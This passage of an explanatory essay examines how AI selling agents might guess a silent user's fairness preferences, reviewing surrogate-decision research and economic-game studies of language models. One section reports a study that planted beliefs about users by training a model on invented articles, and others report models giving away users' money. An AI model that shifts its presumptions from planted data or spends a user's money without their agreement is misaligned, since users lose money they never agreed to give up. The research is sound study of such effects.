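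Decision theorists call this the value of information. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes that an AI agent estimate how much the answer to each possible question would improve its expected results, subtract a fixed penalty for asking, and ask the question with the highest net value. If no question has a positive net value, the agent acts without asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar rule, and in one of its tests a message carries no penalty unless it exceeds a word limit, after which the penalty rises with length.

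An answer is worth less when less money is at stake. If the seller would pay £2 to avoid the trouble of answering, the agent should ask only when the gain is above about £27. But an answer may also apply to later sales. A seller who plans to clear out a shed could tell the agent once whether to leave some of the gain to the buyers. That answer might be worth much more than one about a single lamp.

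### When asking doesn't work

Asking the seller first risks losing the buyer. With the 2017 figure, an agent that splits at once gets every seller 50 units, while an agent that asks first gets them an average of 57.4 if the sale still goes ahead. If there is more than a 13% chance that the buyer will leave before the seller replies, the agent should act without asking.

The agent can't ask the seller while the seller is on a flight. It would have been better to ask earlier, when the seller handed over the keys to the shed.

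An agent can also ask too often. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies agents with several tasks that share one person's attention, so a question about one task can use up time that another task needs more. An agent can save that attention by looking for the missing information elsewhere, and if it does ask, it can do other work while it waits. Someone who gets 40 questions a day may also start tapping "yes" to all of them, so the agent would learn very little from the answers.

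Even a careful answer may depend on how the agent words the question. Capraro and Vanzo (2019), in *The power of moral words*, had 567 Americans decide whether they or a stranger would get 50 cents. Only the names of the options changed. When the choice was whether to "steal" from the stranger, 29.5% let the stranger have the money, compared with 5% when it was whether to "boost" the stranger. A separate group of 221 people rated how right or wrong each wording sounded, and these ratings predicted the choices well. Most of the effect came from the extremes, since "give", "donate", "demand" and "take" did not differ significantly from one another.

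An agent that asks "Should I squeeze the buyer for the last £50?" will probably get more generous answers than one that asks "Should I give away £50 of your money?" Telling the seller that the buyer will pay up to £200 and asking what price they want would be more neutral, though no wording is completely neutral. If the wording made half of the selfish sellers in the 2017 sample feel obliged to say "split it", the value of asking would fall from 7.4 units to 3.7.

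### How well do stand-ins guess?

If the agent can't reach the seller, it could ask the seller's wife or brother. Relatives who make decisions for incapacitated patients face a similar task, and researchers have often checked their guesses by asking patients which treatments they would want in imaginary situations and separately asking the relatives to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of people. The relatives were right about 68% of the time. People the patients had picked did no better than the legal next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not make the guesses more accurate.

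Some evidence does favor discussion. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study by Sulmasy and colleagues in which pairs who had talked about the patient's preferences did noticeably better.

A high success rate can also hide poor guessing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, relatives of 200 patients predicted whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and 96% were right. But only five patients refused the drug, and the relatives identified just one of them. Across all four situations in the study, relatives and patients agreed 76.5% of the time, which was little or no better than chance once the researchers allowed for how common each answer was.

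The agent could make the same mistake about sellers. If 14.8% are selfish, an agent that assumes everybody is fair-minded will be right 85% of the time, while a brother who can identify each kind of seller will be right only about 68% of the time. But a stand-in can be useful even if they are wrong more often than the default. Following the brother's guesses would reduce the expected loss from 7.4 units to 5.1, because he would identify about two thirds of the sellers for whom a split is a serious mistake.

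Stand-ins are less useful when they are overconfident or merely describe what they would want themselves. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, studied 667 people over 50 in Switzerland. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's end-of-life wishes rather well or very well, but between 35% and 81% were right, depending on the question. On average, they gave their partner's exact answer on a four-point scale for 5.1 of 11 questions, but correctly judged whether something was important to their partner for 8.6. A brother may likewise know that the seller cares about fairness without knowing whether that means £150 or £180. Another study, *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own.

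People who know someone well may not predict that person's wishes any better than a simple rule does. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule based on surveys of the American public, which predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and relatives were right in 78.4% of the same cases. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), statistical models trained on data from 1,811 Swiss people predicted whether someone would want resuscitation better than partners did, with an accuracy of up to 70.6%. Choosing whether to be resuscitated is very different from pricing a bicycle, but these results are a reason not to assume that the seller's brother knows best what the seller would want.

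### What people choose and what they say

The seller's own past choices may be better evidence. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked Americans to choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in 13 similar pairs. For each of the 267 people in the final analysis, one agent saw only the choices and another saw only the instructions. The agent with the choices correctly predicted 74% of the person's later choices, compared with 71% for the agent with the instructions and 65% for an agent that had no information about the person.

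Two past choices were as informative as a written instruction if people differed on them, but two easy choices, where one lottery was plainly better, were not. The instructions seem to have been poorly written, because when an AI system described each person's preferences from their choices, an agent that followed the description was right 73% of the time.

People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Past choices worked better for 46% of them, written instructions worked better for 28%, and the two methods tied for the rest. When Ellis and Huang let people pick an agent, only 56% of those for whom the choice made a difference picked the better one, which is not significantly better than chance.

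The experiment was about risk, and the result could be different for fairness. People have more reason to hide greed than to hide their attitude to risk, so when the subject is fairness, their choices might be even more informative than their words. But a past choice may reflect circumstances that no longer apply. A seller who sold a pushchair cheaply to a neighbour may have wanted to please the neighbour, and may want the full price from a stranger.

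Even weak evidence can change the agent's default. With 24% of sellers selfish, keeping is better, but splitting becomes better after any evidence at least 1.6 times as likely to come from a fair-minded seller as from a selfish one. In the earlier example, a request for "a sensible price" was twice as likely to come from a fair-minded seller, so it would lower the chance that this seller is selfish from 24% to about 14%, below one in six.

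### Defaults for one person at a time

In *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data*, Porat and Strahilevitz (2014) take this much further by proposing that the law assign people different defaults based on their characteristics, personalities and past behaviour. For example, they cite research in which 55% of married fathers but only 34% of married mothers left everything to their spouse, so a single inheritance rule for people who die without a will fits one group worse than the other.

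Porat and Strahilevitz's more ambitious plan gives a small group of people, whom they call guinea pigs, plenty of information and time to choose their terms. Everyone else gets the terms chosen by the guinea pigs they most resemble. A broker could similarly walk 200 sellers through the bicycle sale, record the prices they want, and match each new client to the sellers most like them. Porat and Strahilevitz would also let a personalised default take account of outsiders. For organ donation, they suggest that the default should be to donate for people who would object only weakly, and not to donate for groups likely to object strongly. By the same logic, an agent might give a buyer the benefit of the doubt only when the seller seems unlikely to mind much.

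How well this would work depends on what the agent knows. Age, income, education and sex predicted β poorly in the Swiss data, so matching sellers on them would achieve little. More revealing evidence, such as how someone tips, what they give to charity and how they write to people who owe them money, is also more private. Porat and Strahilevitz accept that strict privacy rules could prevent the personalisation they want, and that its benefits would lead more people to give up private information. They would let anyone reject personalised defaults, and are open to using them only for people who opt in. Opting in seems safer, since they cite research in which only about one in 200 American consumers opted out of a default that let banks share their financial information.

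A seller also has reason to worry that a buyer's agent could learn from such a profile that the seller usually splits the gain, and then refuse to offer more than £150.

Doctors and philosophers are having a similar argument about patients. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a proposal to train a language model on a patient's own writing and records so that it can predict which treatment they would want. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, replies that if the records contain evidence of the patient's wishes, somebody can read them, and if they don't, the model will produce a plausible guess based on other people. This is a good objection when the evidence is a single clear letter, but it is less convincing when the evidence is a thousand small choices that nobody has time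 to read, and the bicycle calculation suggests that small clues can matter. If the agent relies on such clues, it should be able to show the seller which ones it used, so that the seller can correct it.

### An order of steps

The law usually puts evidence about the particular person before any general presumption, and the costs of guessing wrong support the same order. An agent selling the bicycle could proceed as follows:

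1. Rule out anything that no instruction could permit, such as inventing another bidder or hiding a worn brake cable.
2. Follow what the seller has said about the buyer or the price. If they have said nothing, look for choices they made in similar sales, using only records they have agreed to share.
3. Work out what each mistake would cost, whether the seller could undo it, and how much weight the buyer's gain should have. Try more than one scale, and be suspicious of an answer that changes with the scale.
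4. Ask if the answer could change the price and is worth more than the trouble and the risk of losing the buyer. Ask early, name the prices, and find out whether the answer applies to other sales.
5. If the seller is out of reach, consult someone who knows them, but ask what the seller has done in the past and not what a decent person would do.
6. If the agent still has to guess, choose the price with the lowest expected loss. If it has no idea what sellers are like, limit the worst loss.
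7. Afterwards, tell the seller what the buyer would have paid and offer to send some of the money back. If they accept, start from a lower price next time.

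## What do AI agents presume about their users?

Few people who use software to sell something will have gone through those steps with it. If they say nothing about fairness, the software still has to name a price, and that price depends on habits it acquired in training. Most AI agents run on language models, which developers train first on huge amounts of text and then on people's ratings of the models' answers. Either stage could teach a model to share. Economists have begun to measure these habits with the same games they use to study people.

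### How much do language models give away?

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve paper, tested ten freely downloadable models on a version of the dictator game. The other player could reject the model's offer, but the model then kept everything. Most of the models offered close to half, whatever the size of the sum. The main exceptions were Google's Gemma 3, which offered nothing, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which usually offered little.

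In eight of the ten models, the estimated β, the weight on the other player's gain when one is ahead, was between about 1.5 and 3.7, compared with roughly 0.4 in people. This game is poorly suited to telling a β of 0.6 from a β of 2, because any β above one half leads to an equal split when the total is fixed. The estimates therefore don't show that the models would throw away their own money just to reduce their lead, which is what a β above 1 literally means.

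Some of the sharing may come from what the models have read about how people play these games. Microsoft's Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by pointing out that people commonly accept offers of 40–50%, although in this game it would have earned more from a refusal. Cook and colleagues then kept the payoffs the same but changed the scenario. In one version, a currency trader could offer an institutional buyer a discount, and would get the full market price if the buyer refused. Offers moved towards zero, and both Llama 4 models gave no discount.

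That doesn't prove the models' fairness was superficial, because people are also less generous to distant or anonymous strangers, and few would offer a bank a discount it hadn't asked for. But selling a bicycle sounds more like a trade than a game about sharing, so the near-even splits probably overstate how much a model would give away in a sale.

Newer models also behave differently from one task to the next. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8, in versions small enough for the researchers to run themselves. In simple choices about who gets what, with no instructions about priorities, all three gave their own payoff and the other player's about equal weight and put almost no weight on the gap between them. With those weights, no price for the bicycle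 is preferable to another, because the two gains always add up to £100.

The same models then played three games in which each player's decisions affected the other, such as paying into a common fund. The weight they gave the other player's payoff fell almost to zero, which would make the price £200. Predictions based on the simple choices underestimated the models' own earnings in every game. A developer who checked an agent's fairness with a questionnaire could therefore be badly wrong about how it would bargain.

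Explicit instructions worked better. In the games, the estimated weight on the other player averaged 0.05 when Abels and colleagues told the models to value only their own payoff, and 0.93 when the instruction was to value only the other player's. Smaller differences in the instructions sometimes had little effect. Profiles meant to put a third and a half of their total weight on money, as opposed to equality or the environment, came out at 0.47 and 0.48.

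### Playing for itself or advising a person

In most of these games, the model gives up money that is supposedly its own. It has no use for money, so its willingness to share is weak evidence of what it would do with a user's. Cook and colleagues provide a partial check because they asked each model both to play "Player A" and to advise Player A. The table shows their estimates of the share each model offered the other player.

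| Model | Taking Player A's part | Advising Player A |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45% | 1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 44% | 1% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 51% | 6% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 44% | 30% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 47% | 35% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 49% | 44% |
| Phi 4 | 45% | 52% |
| OLMo 2 | 54% | 53% |

Five of the ten models advised Player A to offer almost nothing, though three of those five offered about half when they played as Player A themselves. The other five recommended giving away between 30% and 53%. For the bicycle, the models' advice would range from about £147 to £200, and a user would have little reason to suspect that it depended so much on the choice of model.

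*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) found a similar change in the ultimatum game, in which both players get nothing if the second rejects the first's offer. Average offers ranged from 7.5% of the money for GPT-5 mini to 68% for a small Llama model. With $10 to divide with another AI, a larger Llama model offered about 92% when it played for itself and 20% when it advised a person. GPT-5 mini and a DeepSeek model also offered 10 to 13 percentage points less when advising, while Gemma and Mistral models' offers hardly changed.

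The ultimatum game is a less direct test of fairness, because even a selfish player must guess what the other player will accept. Many of the models' explanations were about avoiding rejection. In one case, Mistral's model advised its user to keep $1 and give the other $9 to an AI, so that the user wouldn't end up with nothing.

Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much the user would lose by following such advice, assuming that a human opponent rejects any offer below 25%. DeepSeek's advice would lose the user about 31% of what they could have earned, GPT-5 mini's about 92% and Gemma's all of it. The last two did so badly because their offers were usually too low to be accepted. The agent selling the bicycle knows that the buyer will pay £200, but an agent without that knowledge can fail its user by asking for too much as well as too little.

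### When the money belongs to a user

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested this more directly. The researchers told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, that it was deciding for a busy user who might receive tokens depending on its answer, but they did not say how generous the user was. Given 100 of the user's tokens, GPT-4o gave an average of 49 to a stranger. The 300 Americans in the experiment, deciding for themselves, gave away 27. Giving away the same shares of the gain on the bicycle would mean a price of £151 from the agent and £173 from the people it might act for.

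GPT-4o was even more generous when the stranger received more for each token given. It gave away 64 tokens when the stranger received two for each one, and 39 when the stranger received only half a token. People gave 29 and 28 in the same situations. Each token was worth a tenth of a cent, so nobody lost much, but a model with the same habits could give away a lot of money over thousands of sales.

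Negotiation can also benefit both sides. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports who gained in a trial of such negotiations. Its 243 participants played in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them. Depending on the game, they could get advice from an AI system before acting, get its comments on their own plans, or let it take a turn for them.

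The option to hand their turns to the system raised users' scores by only an estimated 0.028, on a scale where 1 is the best possible result, and the increase was not statistically significant. Adjusting for people who never used the option to propose a trade raised the estimate to 0.043, which was still not significant. The gain was clearer for counterparts who acted without assistance, whose surplus rose by 21.6%.

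The agent achieved this by proposing trades that created more value in total, not by giving away its user's chips, and a trade went ahead only if another player accepted it. People playing without AI tended to make cautious trades, such as one chip for one chip, which look fair but left both sides poorer than they needed to be. An agent can help a third party this way without guessing how generous its user is, but it can't do the same with the price of the bicycle, because the price only divides the gain between buyer and seller.

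### Users expect the agent to resemble them

He and colleagues also asked their participants to predict what GPT-4o would do for a user, and paid them for accuracy. On average, they expected it to give away 32 tokens, much closer to the 27 they had given away themselves than to the 49 it actually gave. In all nine tasks that participants had also faced themselves, including choices about risk and about waiting for money, their average prediction was closer to their own choices than to GPT-4o's. Participants who used AI more often did not predict better.

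People also expected the agent to share their individual tastes. Someone who gave away 10 more tokens than average predicted that the model would give away about 3.5 more. When He and colleagues repeated the experiment with predictions about other people, they found a similar tendency, although those predictions were much more accurate on average.

A seller who expects the agent to charge about £168 may see no need to give instructions, so an agent shouldn't interpret the seller's silence as agreement to a price of £151.

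He and colleagues show mathematically that such mistakes lead people to delegate too much, and that a better agent can leave them worse off. Suppose selling her bicycle herself would cost the owner £18 worth of trouble. An agent would miss the price she wants by £40, but she expects it to miss by only half that, £20, so she sells the bicycle herself. The developer then reduces the agent's error to £30. She now expects an error of £15, so she lets the agent sell the bicycle and loses £30 instead of £18.

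### Training a model to be selfish or Kantian

A developer could choose an agent's preferences deliberately. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained one version of GPT-4o to be self-interested and another to follow a Kantian rule. They cite earlier evidence that AI agents serve their users' interests poorly, including 2025 negotiation trials in which the agents overpaid.

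The self-interested type maximises its own expected payoff. The Kantian type gives half of its weight to that payoff and half to what it would get if the other player followed the same strategy. If κ is the weight on the second part, its utility is

(1 − κ) × own payoff against the expected opponent + κ × own payoff if both act alike,

with κ set at 0.5.

The training examples came from a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before replying. In one example, the players get 81 points each if both cooperate and 38 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 34. A selfish second player answers cooperation with defection, since 90 is more than 81. Based on data from human players, a selfish first player expects 28% of second players to return cooperation and 11% to cooperate after a defection. It therefore expects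 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 points from cooperating and 43.7 from defecting, so it cooperates.

The Kantian type also cooperates when it moves first, but it returns cooperation when it moves second. Each player is equally likely to move first, and human players who move first cooperate 33% of the time. Returning cooperation earns an average of 49.7 points against human players and 81 if everyone does it, so the Kantian type values it at 65.3. Exploiting a cooperator earns an average of 51.2 against human players but only 62 if everyone does it, so the Kantian type values it at 56.6.

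Lu and colleagues trained each version on just 400 examples of this kind, with different payoffs and a worked answer in every one. They then tested both versions on other games as well. The table compares the two versions with the original GPT-4o and with people.

| Behaviour | People | Original GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Kantian version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
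| Returns money in a trust game | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Offers an equal split in an ultimatum game | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |
| Estimated β | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

The training worked as intended in the prisoner's dilemma. Results were less convincing in the ultimatum game, which is the closest of these games to pricing a bicycle. The self-interested version always offered an equal split, which made sense because it predicted that people would accept an unequal one at most half of the time. People actually accepted unequal offers between 81% and 96% of the time, depending on the amounts. An unequal offer would therefore have earned more in every case, which shows that a selfish agent can look fair when its predictions about people are wrong.

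The Kantian version didn't behave like its type either. Lu and colleagues explain that a consistent Kantian would offer an unequal split and accept any offer. A player who is equally likely to be on either side gets the same on average from an equal or an unequal split, while a rejection leaves both players with almost nothing. Kantian preferences therefore differ from a taste for equality. A Kantian seller who was happy for every seller to charge £200 could charge it too.

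GPT-4o had cooperated at high rates whichever of the two types its instructions described, so the descriptions alone were not enough. The newer models that Abels and colleagues tested followed their instructions more closely, so this problem may be shrinking.

Lu and colleagues also had the agents set prices for two competing firms. When the instructions encouraged high prices, the original GPT-4o charged close to what a monopolist would, and the Kantian version charged the least of the three versions. When the instructions stressed competition, the self-interested version charged the competitive price and the Kantian version charged less. Cooperation between sellers is bad for their customers, so a developer that wants a considerate agent has to decide which third parties the agent should consider.

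Switching models can also change an agent's apparent preferences without anyone intending it. OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated in the same games, except by accepting offers. Even GPT-4o was inconsistent. In He and colleagues' experiment, it cooperated 10% of the time when playing a prisoner's dilemma for a user, compared with 57% for people. That game had different payoffs and simultaneous moves, so the user's presence may not explain the difference.

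### What models learn about the people who use them

Training text about users may also affect what a model presumes about them. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of the model Qwen3-32B on invented articles about how people use AI. The articles covered the same tasks but gave users different motives, such as helping others, advancing their own careers or exploiting people.

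The copy trained on articles about exploitative users attributed bad intent to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies. In a trust game, it sent $7.30 out of $10 to a person with a record of ten fair exchanges, but $3.70 to an AI user with the same record. Its preference for tasks that helped the user over tasks that helped a third party almost disappeared. Beliefs shifted noticeably even when these articles made up only 1% of the training text.

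Kumar and colleagues' results suggest another way a presumption about users could become self-confirming. If agents usually charge the full price, articles about them will describe users who want the full price, and later models will learn from those articles. However, the researchers planted extreme beliefs and didn't test how the models would bargain for a user.

### A copy of the user or a tool with limits?

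*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), a report about how much risk AI agents should take, distinguishes two ways to view an agent. A proxy agent acts for its user and should take the risks the user would take. An off-the-shelf tool behaves as its maker decides, within limits, and people choose whether to use it. The distinction applies equally to fairness. A proxy would charge £150 for one seller and £200 for another, depending on what each would charge. A tool might always aim for £200 or always split the gain, and its maker would tell users which.

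Each approach has a practical weakness. A proxy needs information about its user and has to act on it. When Cook and colleagues told models to think like one of 60 invented people, the choice of person explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but less than 6% in the other models they analysed. A Mistral model playing an accountant still offered 45% and justified it in an accountant's language. A tool needs users who understand what it will do, and the participants in the experiment by He and colleagues mostly didn't.

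Legal scholars tend to start from loyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* argues that computer scientists have paid too little attention to loyalty and to the third parties an agent deals with, both central to agency law. It also compares an agent's implied authority with the problem of building AI systems whose goals nobody has fully specified. That comparison favours an agent that treats its user's goals as uncertain and looks for evidence of them. As with human agents, though, loyalty does not determine whether a silent user wants £150 or £200.

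OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in October 2026, bases its models' behaviour on faithfulness to human intent and treats instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people value. Honesty and minimising harm are also among its five main values. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 tells its Claude models not to harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf, and to treat people who are not their principals with decency and care.

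These provisions would stop an agent from inventing a rival bidder or hiding a worn brake cable. They help less with price, because being faithful to the seller's intent offers little guidance when the seller hasn't formed one, and an honest, considerate agent could still ask for £200. Both documents therefore resemble the off-the-shelf approach where they set limits and the proxy approach within them, but they leave the agent to guess how fair its user is.

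### One default for millions of users

A human broker who is too soft or too greedy affects a few hundred clients, and another broker may err in the opposite direction. A language model can make the same mistake for millions of users, so the errors all favour the same side. An update can then reverse them overnight, even though no user has changed their mind.

People on the other side of a deal can also learn how a widely used agent behaves, and they have much more reason to study it than to study a single broker. Suppose buyers know that the agent splits any gain it finds equally, and it has to rely on what they tell it. A buyer who would pay £200 can then claim a limit of £150. If the seller's minimum is £100, the agent will sell the bicycle for £125, although even a seller who wanted an equal split should have received £150. A default of asking for the highest price is harder to exploit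 in this way, which is a reason to prefer it even if most users are fair-minded.

But a developer can learn about its users more easily than a broker can. It could ask a sample of them what they would want in various sales, check whether its agent does that, and publish the results. It could also ask every user when they first set up the agent, which would take seconds and could improve hundreds of later decisions.

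The question should say what the agent will do if the user doesn't answer, since people are likely to guess wrong. It should also name actual prices instead of offering a dial like the one that encouraged cheating in the die-roll studies. Many users will probably still skip the question, as most of Vanguard's investors did when they could choose how their funds voted. The developer will have to decide what the agent does for those users.
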